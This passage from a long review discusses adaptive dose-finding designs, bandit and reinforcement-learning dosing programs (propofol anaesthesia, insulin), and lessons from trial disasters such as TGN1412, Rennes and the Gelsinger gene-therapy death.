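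Iasonos and colleagues also tried starting the next patient while one earlier result was still missing. This shortened the trials substantially and left accuracy about the same. They recommended it over treating patients in threes because fewer patients got doses that were too low.

Even the better of these methods missed the right dose in a third to a half of the trials in most situations. With 20 patients, the estimate of the risk at the chosen dose is also imprecise. Iasonos and colleagues found that a reasonably precise estimate would take 35 to 45 patients when there are eight doses. Garrett-Mayer similarly points out that many of the safety objections apply to any design that treats four or fewer patients at each dose.

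### Fifty-three trials on real patients

Simulated patients follow whatever curve the statistician gives them, so trials in real patients are a harder test of the method. An early report, *Practical implementation of a modified continual reassessment method for dose-finding trials* (Piantadosi, Fisher and Grossman, 1998), describes two trials that used a modified version. They needed slightly more than half the patients the researchers would have expected with a conventional design, and no patient got a dangerously high dose. But the figure for the conventional design was only an expectation, and two trials could easily have gone well by luck.

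Iasonos and O'Quigley (2014), in *Adaptive dose-finding studies*, reviewed 53 cancer trials published between January 2003 and September 2013. All of them used the continual reassessment method, a version with overdose control, or a version for side effects that appear late. On average, a trial tested five doses on 25 to 35 patients over two years. They report these averages:

| Measure | Average |
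|---|---|
| Patients with a dose-limiting toxicity | 18% |
| Patients with one, at doses above the maximum tolerated dose | 36% |
| Patients treated at the maximum tolerated dose | 39% |
| Patients treated at that dose or one level either side | 74% |

In a trial of 30 patients, these figures would mean about five dose-limiting toxicities, with 12 patients at the maximum tolerated dose and about ten more one level away. A trial that spread its patients evenly over five doses would treat 20% at the maximum tolerated dose and at most 60% within one level of it. The real trials treated a larger share at that dose and a somewhat larger share within one level of it.

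In these trials, the method did not cause as many severe side effects as feared. The 18% rate is below the usual target range of 20% to 33%, and Iasonos and O'Quigley note that it is lower than in previous reports. Even at doses above the maximum tolerated dose, the average rate was 36%, only slightly higher than the 33% that many trials accept. That figure may overstate the true risk, since researchers classify a dose as too high partly because they happened to see several toxicities at that dose.

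The 53 trials are much weaker evidence about the original 1990 method. Le Tourneau and colleagues write that most model-based designs add restrictions for safety, such as a limit on how far the dose can rise at once. So the trials mostly show that the method is safe with its restrictions, and can't show how many patients the restrictions protected. Each trial also estimated its own maximum tolerated dose, and if that estimate was wrong, some of the patients counted as getting the right dose did not get it. O'Quigley, one of the two reviewers, had helped to invent the method. A review of published trials would also miss any that went badly and were never published.

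Most cancer researchers did not adopt the method even after the restrictions were added. *Is more better?* cites a search that found 1,712 reports of dose-finding trials from 2008 to the first half of 2014, of which 92 (about 5%) used a model-based method. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, a later review covering 2020 to 2022, still describes 3+3 as the most widely used of the designs that follow a fixed procedure.

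Wheeler, Mander and colleagues call uptake of the continual reassessment method "incredibly slow" and argue that this puts trial participants and later patients at risk. They name lack of knowledge as the most notable barrier. Safety fears probably contributed, since Garrett-Mayer wrote that poor understanding of the method made some clinicians and reviewers wary of it. The 3+3 rule needs no statistician on call and no guess at the dose-toxicity curve, but Garrett-Mayer writes that people are comfortable with it mostly because it is common. In simulations by Iasonos and colleagues, the 3+3 rule was much less accurate than the continual reassessment method at finding the right dose, except when that dose was near the lowest tested.

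### Learning about benefit as well as harm

All of these designs look for the highest tolerable dose and leave later trials to test whether the drug works. This approach makes less sense for drugs that act on a particular molecule in the tumour, because their benefit may stop growing once the dose is high enough to block that molecule. Suppose doses 2, 3 and 4 of such a drug shrink tumours in 30%, 50% and 50% of patients, with toxicity risks of 5%, 12% and 25%. A trial with a target toxicity risk of 25% would choose dose 4, which has about twice the risk of dose 3 and no extra benefit.

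*Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents SEEDA, a bandit algorithm for this problem. SEEDA is designed to maximise the total benefit to the patients in the trial while keeping toxicity within a limit with high probability. A second version handles drugs whose benefit rises and then levels off, as in the example. SEEDA can stay well below the toxicity limit, whereas the continual reassessment method aims for a particular toxicity rate.

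Shen and colleagues report that SEEDA found the best dose more often than leading trial designs and needed fewer patients. These results come from numerical experiments on synthetic and real-world datasets. They show how the algorithm performs when patients respond like those in the data, but not how it would cope with late side effects or with doctors who disagree about whether a symptom counts as dose-limiting.

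*Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials* (Kanrar, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea at a later stage, in phase IIb trials, which compare several doses and a placebo after earlier trials have provided some evidence of safety. Its method is a contextual bandit, which uses measurements such as a patient's age or severity of illness to choose the dose.

The method runs Thompson sampling on benefit and safety at once. For each dose, the program draws a plausible benefit and a plausible safety score for the patient, given the data so far. It then combines them:

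score = w × benefit + (1 − w) × safety

The researchers set the weight w, between 0 and 1, in advance. Suppose that in one draw, dose A has a benefit of 0.8 and a safety score of 0.4, while dose B has 0.6 and 0.9. With w at 0.9, A scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.63. With w at 0.5, B scores higher, 0.75 to 0.60. Kanrar and colleagues suggest a high weight on benefit in cancer, where patients may accept more risk, and a lower one for skin diseases.

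This method trades harm against benefit without setting a limit on harm. It can still choose a dose with a poor safety score if the benefit is large enough, a weakness it shares with any scheme that subtracts harm from the reward. Setting the weight also requires a medical judgement about how much harm a given benefit is worth, and people on the same trial team could reasonably disagree about it.

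The method also gives every dose a minimum probability of being assigned, however badly that dose has done. With a minimum of 5%, a trial of 300 adaptively assigned patients would give the worst-looking dose to at least 15 of them on average. Kanrar and colleagues need this minimum because the trial could not properly estimate a dose's effect if the program stopped using it. The Michigan trial had this problem because only one patient received conventional treatment. Kanrar and colleagues also assign the first patients to all the doses with equal probability, and they use confidence intervals designed to remain valid when researchers check the results repeatedly and stop early. The intervals are only approximately valid, and they require enough patients at the start.

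In simulations by Kanrar and colleagues, the method balanced benefit and safety better than equal randomisation or a bandit that considered only benefit. They also applied it to data from a recent phase IIb study, and the results agreed with the study's findings. Those patients had already been treated, so the algorithm did not choose their doses. They write that human oversight remains essential, and they limit their claims to short trials in which a drug's effect stays roughly constant.

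## Trials that harmed volunteers, and what happened to trust

People wrote the protocols and chose the doses in the early drug trials that ended in disaster in Pennsylvania in 1999, London in 2006 and Rennes in 2016. Reinforcement learning did not cause any of these well-known accidents, but they are relevant to a program that learns on patients because they show how many people a fast schedule can injure before anyone sees the first result. They also show how regulators, companies and volunteers responded.

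The volunteers in London and Rennes were healthy. Unlike cancer patients in a phase I trial, who might benefit from the drug, they had nothing to gain medically, so there was much less to justify the risk.

### Six doses in an hour

TGN1412 was an antibody meant to treat leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis. It activated T cells, a type of white blood cell, by attaching to a protein on them called CD28. In rodents it acted mainly on the T cells that restrain the immune system, even though most T cells carry CD28. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) suggests that the root cause of the accident may have been a failure to find out why the drug was so selective in rodents.

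The German company TeGenero hired a contractor, Parexel, to run the first human trial in a rented unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London. The plan had four dose levels, from 0.1 to 5 mg per kilogram of body weight. At each level, six volunteers would get the drug and two a placebo, all on the same day. The first eight men came in on 13 March 2006. The doctors who later treated them describe what happened in Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*. Together with the Royal Statistical Society's record of the dosing times, their report gives this timeline:

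| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:00 | The first volunteer gets TGN1412 |
| 08:10 | The second gets a placebo |
| 08:20 to 09:00 | Five more get TGN1412, ten minutes apart |
| 09:10 | The last gets a placebo |
| From about 09:00 | Severe headaches begin, followed by back pain, shivering and vomiting |
| Late morning to early afternoon | Blood pressure falls in all six men who got the drug |
| About 20:40 | The sickest man goes to intensive care |
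| Around midnight | The other five follow |

The drug had set off a *cytokine storm*, in which immune cells release a flood of signalling proteins and cause inflammation throughout the body. The men's lungs and kidneys began to fail, and their blood stopped clotting normally. All six needed dialysis, and two needed ventilators. All survived, but BBC News' *Big rise in volunteers for medical trials* reports permanent damage to their immune systems.

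The earliest headache came 50 minutes after a dose. Even if it was the first volunteer's, the fifth man was already getting the drug by then. The accident happened at the lowest of the four doses, so a rule that limits how fast the dose rises, like those in cancer trials, would not have prevented it. A lower starting dose might have, and a longer gap between volunteers would have reduced the number of men injured.

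### What the inquiries found

The British regulator, the MHRA, found no error in how the drug had been made, diluted or given. It did criticise Parexel for several lapses, such as having no formal arrangement for 24-hour medical cover, according to The Scientist's *Drug effect blamed in UK trial*. Science|Business' *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial* (2007) reports that a government-appointed expert group concluded that the laboratory and animal studies "did not predict a safe dose for use in humans", although they had met the rules of the time.

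The Royal Statistical Society's closer review of the trial's design found that an immunologist had told the ethics board the risk of a cytokine reaction was low but could not be ruled out. Neither the board nor the MHRA's medical assessor questioned the ten-minute gaps between volunteers. According to the protocol, the total of 32 volunteers had no formal statistical basis. Blood samples went to an outside laboratory, so the doctors did not have the results while the men were getting worse. Waiting between volunteers is of limited use if the results that would reveal a problem arrive after the next dose.

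Six of the eight men fell ill, and they were exactly the six who got the drug. Given six illnesses, the standard statistical test puts the probability of that match arising by chance at 1 in 28, or 3.6%. By that measure the evidence is surprisingly weak, not much stronger than the early evidence for ECMO, which statisticians argued about for a decade, yet nobody doubted that TGN1412 was to blame. The Royal Statistical Society explains that the test leaves out what everyone knew about the reactions, which almost never occur in healthy men on a placebo and which all began within a couple of hours of the dose.

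The MHRA tightened its rules within weeks. From 1 May 2006 it required extra expert advice before approving the first human trial of any similar drug. The sponsors of six trials that had not yet started agreed to suspend them until they had that advice. The idea behind these restrictions predated the accident. Three days after it, *The Times* cited a pharmaceutical textbook on the need for long enough gaps between volunteers.

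### What it costs to dose one volunteer first

The expert group's interim report recommended giving the first dose to one person in trials like this one, then waiting long enough for a reaction to appear, according to Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*. Trial designers call this person a *sentinel*. The Royal Statistical Society went further, asking for a justified gap between each volunteer and the next unless the sponsor could show that the risk was low enough to skip it. The society saw no compelling reason to dose volunteers together apart from speed, cost, convenience and less variable measurements of the drug in the blood.

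We can use the TGN1412 protocol to calculate how much time such a gap would take. The protocol required 14 days of observation between dose levels, so if everyone at a level were dosed together, the last volunteers would have received their dose 42 days after the first. The table compares this schedule with two slower plans that use a one-day gap. It also shows how many of the six volunteers at one dose level would be harmed, assuming that any reaction appears before the next dose and that the trial then stops.

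| Plan | Day of last dose | Harmed if the drug harms everyone | Average harmed if it harms one in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six together | 42 | 6 | 2.0 |
| One first, five the next day | 46 | 1 | 1.4 |
| One each day | 62 | 1 | 0.9 |

For a drug like TGN1412, a single sentinel gives as much protection as dosing one person a day and adds only four days to the whole trial. It works less well when only some people react. If the drug harms one person in three, the sentinel has a two-thirds chance of being fine, and the other five then get it together. The average number harmed is

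1/3 + (2/3 × 5/3) ≈ 1.4

Dosing one person a day never harms more than one volunteer at that level, but it makes the trial almost half as long again.

The placebo complicates the schedule. If 12 volunteers are dosed in six pairs, with one person in each pair on the drug and the other on the placebo, the trial needs five gaps between pairs. Dosing them one at a time in random order requires 11 gaps, but it allows 924 possible orders instead of 64, so it is harder to guess who got the drug. That matters when researchers are counting headaches or nausea, which people also report on a placebo, but it matters much less for organ failure.

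The gap between volunteers' doses also has to suit the drug. In monkeys given TGN1412, two of the signalling proteins peaked after about two hours, but a third took 24 hours. A two-hour gap would probably have been long enough to stop the London trial after one man, since the headaches and back pain all began within 95 minutes. Two hours would not be enough for a drug whose effects build up over several days.

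### Rennes, 2016

The drug BIA 10-2474 blocked FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. Its Portuguese maker, Bial, hoped it would treat pain. Biotrial, a French contractor, ran the trial in Rennes. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* notes that volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 mg with no safety concerns. The trial then moved to repeated daily doses, and the fifth group took 50 mg a day.

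On Sunday 10 January 2016, one man in that group became ill and went to hospital. The next morning, Biotrial gave the others their sixth dose at the usual time. Six volunteers eventually went to hospital. One died and four suffered brain damage, according to Medical Xpress (2016).

The French government's social affairs inspectorate concluded that the protocol broke no rule but did not protect the volunteers well enough (d'Autume and Duhamel, 2016, *Enquête sur des incidents graves*). It had no sentinel, a volunteer who receives the drug before the rest of the group, for the repeated doses. Bial and Biotrial raised the daily dose from 20 mg to 50 mg before they had the blood measurements from the 20 mg group, so they did not know how the drug was building up in the body. The protocol also set a weak limit on raising the dose. It required a halt if at least half of a group had side effects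 bad enough to stop their daily activities, but it gave no threshold for events that put someone in hospital or threatened their life. It also had no rule for stopping within a group.

D'Autume and Duhamel found three major failings in what happened after the first man fell ill:

- Biotrial did not ask the hospital how he was before giving the next dose, although he had been there for more than ten hours and Biotrial itself had recognised that the drug might be responsible.
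- It did not tell the other volunteers about his condition or ask whether they still consented.
- Bial and Biotrial did not inform the French medicines agency until Thursday 14 January, three days after they had stopped the dosing.

The *Rapport du Comité Scientifique Spécialisé Temporaire (CSST) «Inhibiteurs de la FAAH»* (2016), from the expert committee ANSM set up to look for the cause, describes an unusually weak and imprecise drug. BIA 10-2474 began to block other enzymes at 50 to 100 times the concentration that blocked FAAH, compared with about 14,000 times for a similar drug from Pfizer. Its effect on FAAH also rose from nothing to almost complete blockage over an unusually narrow range of concentrations. When a drug behaves like this, results at one dose are a poor guide to the next, and a jump from 20 mg to 50 mg is riskier than it looks. The committee's chairman, Bernard Bégaud,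 told reporters that the trial generally seemed to have followed the rules, even if "common sense" had been neglected.

Watching one sentinel volunteer for a day would not have prevented this accident, because the first man fell ill only after several daily doses. To protect the others, the sentinel would have had to take the drug for most of a week before anyone else started. That would have added about a week at every repeated-dose level, and it might still have failed if he was less sensitive than the rest. A better stopping rule would not have slowed the trial while things were going well. It would have spared the other men the sixth dose, though nobody can say how much of their injury that dose caused.

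*Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that the accident also abruptly halted all other trials of FAAH blockers, including two studies of Pfizer's drug in people with post-traumatic stress. After nearly 18 months, American and European regulators concluded that the harm came from effects specific to BIA 10-2474. Hundreds of people had taken other FAAH blockers without similar problems. The pause delayed research by more than a year on drugs that turned out not to share the fault, though nobody could have been sure of that when it began.

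### The European guideline

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) took effect in February 2018. The first version dated from 2007, the year after the London accident, and dealt with the first dose in humans. The revision also covers trials that, like the one in Rennes, combine single doses, repeated doses and other tests in one protocol.

The guideline calls for a sentinel in every group, for both single and repeated doses. One volunteer gets the drug, and another may get a placebo at the same time. The researchers then wait, review the data and decide whether to dose the rest. The guideline does not set the length of the wait, which depends on how the drug moves through the body and how much about the drug is uncertain. A sponsor can leave out the sentinel if it gives a clear scientific reason.

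The rules for stopping are more exact. In trials on healthy volunteers, dosing must stop if:

- one person has a serious reaction, such as one that requires a stay in hospital, and the drug is a possible cause; or
- two people in the same group have severe reactions that are not classed as serious.

Under the first rule, Biotrial would have had to stop on the Sunday evening. Researchers may not repeat a dose that has triggered a rule for halting dose increases. The protocol should also generally cap the amount of drug in the blood, and researchers have to compare that cap with the highest value in any one volunteer, not the group's average. This avoids a weakness of average-cost limits in reinforcement learning, where an average over ten patients can hide harm to one of them.

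Under the guideline, a protocol may let researchers take longer over a review if new data worry them, but they must apply for a formal change to the trial if they want to shorten the review before raising the dose. A similar rule could let a learning program become more cautious without approval but require approval before it took greater risks.

### Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 when he died in September 1999, in a University of Pennsylvania trial of a gene therapy for OTC deficiency, an inherited liver disorder. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Clinical Trials Put on Hold at Gene-Therapy Lab* reports that in January 2000 the FDA, the American regulator, halted that study and seven others at the university's Institute for Human Gene Therapy. The FDA said that volunteers in the other studies might also face an unreasonable risk.

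The FDA listed 18 serious deficiencies in how the institute had overseen the trial. According to The Daily Pennsylvanian (2000), the agency asked why the researchers had reported animal data late, including the deaths of monkeys in similar experiments. The researchers admitted that they should have told the FDA earlier about reactions in previous patients, but denied that failing to do so had led to Gelsinger's death. Live Science's *Science history* notes that the lead investigator, James Wilson, owned stock in the company developing the therapy.

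The lost reports mattered for safety because a trial that raises the dose step by step depends on someone acting on the earlier results. If the regulator does not hear about reactions in the first patients, it cannot ask for a lower dose or a longer wait, and the risk those patients took does not help protect anyone else.

Gelsinger's father, Paul, at first defended the researchers and blamed the FDA for poor oversight. According to The Daily Pennsylvanian, he changed his mind in January, when the FDA published its findings. He had known for four months that the trial had killed his son, so he probably stopped supporting the institute because of the news about how it had run the trial.

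The family sued, and the university settled for an undisclosed sum and later closed its gene-therapy programme, according to Distillations, a history-of-science magazine. In 2005 the university paid the federal government $514,000, and Wilson accepted restrictions on his human research for five years. The wider effect is harder to measure. The closure of one institute's trials does not establish that the death "stalled the field for a decade", as a Live Science headline puts it. Testing that claim would take yearly counts of gene-therapy trials, volunteers and funding, and even a drop in those could have happened because the early treatments did not work well. Wilson stayed in the field and had a part in later gene therapies, including one for an inherited form of blindness.

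### Volunteers after Northwick Park

The little evidence available suggests that the London accident increased interest in volunteering, although many people had expected it to frighten volunteers away. In *We saw human guinea pigs explode*, Stobbart, Murtagh and colleagues (2007) wrote that the press coverage might affect recruitment of both patients and healthy people. The journalist Peter Mansell reports a claim that enquiries about phase I trials surged after the accident. He doubts that altruism was the reason and suggests that people had learned from the news stories how much they could earn, with advertisements offering £80 to £150 a day.

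BBC News later reported that the number of patients in English trials had trebled in five years, to almost 638,000. This increase is weak evidence about trust in drug companies, because most of these people were patients trying treatments for their own illness, and the government had set up a new body in 2006 to fund and promote such research. There were no exact figures for healthy volunteers, although BBC News said many people believed their numbers had risen too.

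Willingness to volunteer is also a poor measure of trust, because someone who needs the money may sign up for a trial they consider dangerous. The London accident clearly changed how regulators behaved. Within weeks, they suspended trials and asked for more evidence. Losing regulators' trust affects a research team more immediately than losing volunteers' trust, because a trial can't start without approval, however many people apply.

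### Driverless cars and algorithm aversion

Two accidents with driverless cars had a similar pattern, though neither car was exploring in the reinforcement learning sense. In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, and the safety driver was not watching the road. Arizona suspended Uber's tests. Uber stopped testing on all public roads, resumed on a small scale that December, and agreed to sell its self-driving division in 2020.

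In surveys by AAA, the American motoring organisation, the share of drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018. But it had been 78% in early 2017, so the accident may only have reversed a recent drop.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because it said the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024. AAA's figure changed little this time, from 68% in early 2023 to 66% a year later. As with the Gelsinger trial, withheld information seems to have made the regulator's response much harsher.

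Psychologists have tested how people react to an algorithm's mistakes when nobody gets hurt. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster to predict, for example, how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human. The researchers called this *algorithm aversion*. They later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly.

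Logg, Minson and Moore found nearly the opposite in 2019. People gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. Both results can be right, because Logg's participants generally had not watched the algorithm fail. If that explains the difference, patients and doctors might readily accept a learning program at first but abandon it after its early mistakes, and an exploring program makes most of its mistakes early. But a wrong forecast about a student is much less serious than an overdose, and neither experiment shows how people in a hospital would respond.

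### Harm from exploration would be hard to see

These accidents don't show how often a program that explores treatments harms patients, and neither would a few published studies without a disaster. If an algorithm adjusted treatment for ten people and seriously harmed none of them, the risk of serious harm could still be as high as 26% per person, the upper 95% confidence bound.

Harm from exploration would also be harder to recognise than the harm in London, where six healthy men had organ failure and the common cause was obvious. A patient on heparin can bleed under any dosing policy, so a single bleed doesn't show that exploration caused it. Suppose 4% of patients bleed under their doctors' usual dosing and 6% under a program that explores. A trial would need about 1,900 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial would also have to record which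 doses the program chose as experiments, since otherwise nobody could tell a harmful experiment from a dose that had looked best at the time.

Finally, researchers have to report the harm. After Gelsinger's death, American agencies revealed that 691 volunteers in gene-therapy experiments had died or fallen ill in the previous seven years, according to Distillations. The rules required prompt reporting, but researchers had reported only 39 of these cases (less than 6%) promptly. Many of the 691 were probably ill already, and reporting may be much better now. But at that rate, if one patient in each of five studies were seriously harmed, there would be a 75% chance that regulators heard about none of them promptly.

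## Anaesthesia and insulin: policies trained before they met a patient

A reinforcement learning program can do all of its exploring before it treats anyone. Researchers at Texas Tech and Stanford trained one on a simulated patient to control an anaesthetic. With its policy fixed, the program then kept 15 healthy volunteers unconscious. A hospital group in Shanghai later trained an insulin program on the records of almost 13,000 patients. Neither program explored on patients, but each could learn only what its simulator or records contained.

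### Holding a patient at the right depth

Propofol is a short-acting drug that makes people unconscious for surgery. Too little can leave a patient aware during the operation, and too much depresses breathing and blood pressure. In *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*, Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues (2014) measured the depth of anaesthesia with the *bispectral index*, a number a monitor calculates from the brain's electrical activity at the scalp. The index runs from 0 (no activity) to 100 (normal wakefulness). Their volunteers spent about half an hour at a target of 40 and another half hour at 60, a lighter level of anaesthesia.

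The index is an indirect measure. Its developers built the formula by statistically matching features of brain recordings to assessments of how sedated people were. Face muscle movement can raise the index, and ordinary sleep lowers it.

Propofol is also hard to control because its effect on the index takes 2.7 minutes on average to peak. A program can deepen anaesthesia by giving more of the drug, but can lighten it only by stopping the pump and waiting for the body to clear the drug.

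Every five seconds, the program chose one of 15 pump rates, from zero to 6 ml a minute. Its state was the distance between the index and the target, and the change in that distance over the previous 15 seconds. The reward was minus the distance from the target, so an index of 47 with a target of 40 gave a reward of −7.

### Fifty million practice runs

Moore and colleagues used *Q-learning*, a method that Watkins introduced in 1989. The program keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. Each entry estimates the total reward that will follow if the program takes that action now and the best-looking actions afterwards. After each step, basic Q-learning corrects the entry it has just used:

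new Q = old Q + α × (r + γ × best next Q − old Q)

Here r is the reward, α is the size of the correction and γ is the discount on later rewards. "Best next Q" is the highest entry for the patient's new state. Suppose the entry for 2 ml a minute is −25. The program chooses that rate, the index ends up 8 points above the target, and the best entry for the new state is −20. Training began with α = 0.2 and γ = 0.69, so the new estimate is −8 + 0.69 × (−20) = −21.8. The entry moves a fifth of the way towards that estimate, to −24.36. Moore and colleagues used a faster version that also applies part of each correction to earlier choices. After training, the policy is to look up the current state and take the action with the highest entry.

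With γ at 0.69, a reward one minute away counts for about 1% of an immediate one. The drug takes 2.7 minutes to reach its full effect, so this short horizon may have made the program worse at predicting the effects of its doses.

The simulated patient was a 21-year-old man weighing 75 kg. One part of the model tracked how propofol spread from the blood into other tissues and reached the brain after a delay. Another part, a neural network, converted the drug's concentration into an index value, using data from 18 young, healthy volunteers in an earlier study. In each run, the researchers varied the speed at which the drug reached the brain by up to 25% up or down. The same dose could lower the index to 54 at the fastest setting but only to 77 at the slowest.

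Each run started with a random target and random amounts of propofol already in the body, so that training covered situations a sensible policy seldom reaches. The program then made 1,000 decisions over 83 simulated minutes, choosing at random in 1% of them. Training took 50 million runs and about a week on a desktop computer. The runs added up to almost 8,000 years of simulated anaesthesia and included about 500 million randomly chosen doses, many of which would have been dangerous for a real person.

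The researchers then tested the policy on 1,000 simulated patients who differed in age, sex, size and sensitivity to the drug. They added measurement noise and sudden disturbances to imitate surgery. The index stayed within five points of the target 82.4% of the time, just above the goal of 80%, and the lead doctor approved the study in people.

### Why the program stopped learning

Moore and colleagues considered online reinforcement learning a viable candidate for this task. They give three reasons for preferring a fixed policy:

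- It was the better choice when asking an ethics board to approve a study on people.
- It would face lighter regulatory demands if anyone later wanted to sell the system.
- It is easier to make a convincing case that a system is safe and effective if its policy doesn't change.

They imposed this restriction in advance and cite no accident. They knew of no earlier study in which reinforcement learning had directly controlled a patient's treatment, so a learning program could hardly have caused an accident in this field. They also thought further learning was unnecessary because the program had already explored every combination of the two measurements it used.

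The third reason is practical. The researchers tested a table of actions on 1,000 simulated patients, then used the same table to control the pump for the volunteers. If the program had updated the table during the study, each volunteer would have received a slightly different policy, and the test results would have applied only to the first version.

Moore and colleagues didn't compare their policy with one that kept learning, so nobody measured how much further learning would have improved it. For this algorithm, the improvement would probably have been very small. The volunteers spent about 15 hours in total at their targets, or roughly 11,000 decisions, compared with 50 billion in training. By the end of training, the learning rate α had fallen to one hundred-thousandth, so even a very surprising result would hardly have changed an entry. Learning from scratch on the volunteers would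 not have been feasible.

The restriction could be a bigger drawback for a method that needs less data. A controller that adjusts only a few numbers, such as the patient's sensitivity to propofol, might learn something useful within an hour. Moore and colleagues note that other teams had already studied such self-adjusting controllers, so changing a controller during treatment had precedent in anaesthesia.

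### Trouble in the pilot studies

Before the main study, the researchers learned from pilot studies on volunteers, though the program itself was not trained on them. In these pilots, the index sometimes swung above and below its target. The team suspected the software filter that smoothed noise in the readings. A filter averages recent values, so it reacts late, and this delay added to the drug's own. The program would keep the pump running after it had given enough propofol, the index would drop too far, and the program would then wait too long before restarting the pump.

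The researchers replaced the heavy smoothing with *fuzzy* categories. The program treats a reading as partly at the target and partly above it, so a small fluctuation in the signal has less influence. This reduced the swings enough for the study to go ahead. They chose this remedy without surveying the alternatives, because a clinical trial is expensive and hard to interrupt.

Unlike the decision to keep the policy fixed, this change followed a problem in people. It also shows how a fixed policy can be improved between studies. In a shorter report with the same title, Moore, Panousis and colleagues (2010) suggest adding the volunteers' recorded responses to the training data for a later version, which could then go through all the tests again before anyone used it.

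### Results in 15 volunteers

The volunteers were 11 men and four women aged 18 to 26. An anaesthetist started the program with one of the two targets, chosen at random. After the volunteer had been at a steady level for 15 minutes, the researchers electrically stimulated the volunteer's thigh to imitate the disturbance of surgery. They waited another 15 minutes, then repeated the procedure at the other target.

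The goal was again to stay within five points of the target for at least 80% of the time. The 2014 paper's summary of the results doesn't agree with the figures it gives for each volunteer, so the table shows both:

| Target | Summary median | Median of individual figures | Volunteers who reached 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 79.0% | 67.2% | 2 of 15 |
| 60 | 92.8% | 89.1% | 10 of 15 |
| Both together | 85.5% | 76.1% | 4 of 15 |

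Control was good at the lighter target according to both sets of figures. At the deeper target, the program missed the goal narrowly according to the summary and clearly according to the individual figures. The worst result, 27.7%, came from a volunteer who coughed a lot and later admitted to having a cold. The 80% goal was based on the performance of earlier controllers, and nobody had shown that reaching it makes patients safer.

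Moore and colleagues attribute the difference to how propofol works. At high concentrations, extra propofol changes the index less and less. The body's tissues have also stored more of the drug, and they keep releasing it into the blood after the pump stops. The program received only the distance between the index and the target. It therefore responded the same way to a reading of 45 with a target of 40 as to a reading of 65 with a target of 60, although the same dose has a different effect in the two cases. Moore and colleagues propose giving the program the index itself as an extra input. Without that input, neither more training nor online learning would have solved the problem.

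The program was also slow to put people under, taking about 12.5 minutes on average. The reward penalised any distance from the target, including an overshoot, so the program approached it gradually. Anaesthetists normally give a large first dose and correct the overshoot later. A surgeon would not want to wait that long, but treating more patients would not speed up a policy that maximises the wrong reward.

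The program handled differences between people better. Some volunteers needed noticeably more or less propofol than the model predicted for their age, sex and build, and the program still held them near the target. A fixed policy can do this because it responds to the latest reading. If the index is too high, the pump runs faster, whatever the reason. The program doesn't record that a volunteer needs more than usual, so it has to correct for this again after each disturbance.

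### Volunteers who fell asleep

The clearest gap in the simulator appeared when the target rose from 40 to 60. The program correctly stopped the pump and waited for the volunteer to become less deeply unconscious. In one case the index was still near 40 after ten minutes without propofol, although the model predicted it would have risen to almost normal wakefulness. The doctors suspected that the volunteer had fallen asleep. They called out and shook the volunteer's shoulder, the index rose sharply, and the program started giving propofol again.

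The team saw what looked like natural sleep in five of the eight volunteers whose target was raised from 40 to 60. All five needed a doctor to rouse them. They took an average of 14.8 minutes to settle at the new target, compared with 8.4 minutes for the other three. The simulated patient could become unconscious only through propofol, so none of the program's 50 million practice runs included natural sleep. The program's response did not change over the five cases.

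Online learning would not necessarily have helped. The program could not distinguish a sleeping volunteer from a drugged one, so an update based on the sleeper's results could have made the table worse for the next person who was deeply anaesthetised. The doctors recognised the problem because they could compare the index with the model's prediction and knew that people fall asleep in quiet rooms.

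This mistake happened to be safe because it led the program to withhold the drug. An error in the other direction would be more dangerous, because the same policy would give more propofol if muscle activity raised the index while the patient was already deeply unconscious.

Surgery would prevent most natural sleep, but it would bring other conditions the volunteers never faced. Surgical patients usually receive an opioid for pain, and one opioid lowers the index more than expected when combined with propofol. According to its registry entry, Stanford University's *Evaluation of a Closed-Loop Control System for Administering Patient-Specific Anesthesia*, the trial excluded anyone taking opioids. The program also could not reliably manage a long loss of the index signal. Moore and colleagues therefore ask for a study in surgical patients before anyone draws strong conclusions. Even if 15 people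 had no problems, the true risk could still be as high as 18%.

### Learning insulin doses from records

Insulin lowers blood glucose. Too little leaves patients with type 2 diabetes at risk of complications, while too much can cause dangerously low blood glucose. For type 1 diabetes, researchers can train programs on an established simulator that American regulators accept for preclinical tests, according to *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

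Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, built a simulator from hospital records instead. Their system, RL-DITR, used the records of 12,981 patients over 119,941 days of treatment. It has two parts. The *patient model* predicts how a patient's glucose will respond to a dose, and the *policy model* chooses the dose. The training went as follows:

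1. The patient model learned to predict glucose at seven points in the day from a patient's history and insulin doses.
2. The policy model chose doses for the patient model, received a reward based on the predicted glucose, and changed its policy to earn more. It also learned from the rewards in the original records.
3. During the same training, the policy model lost points for departing from the doses that doctors had actually given.

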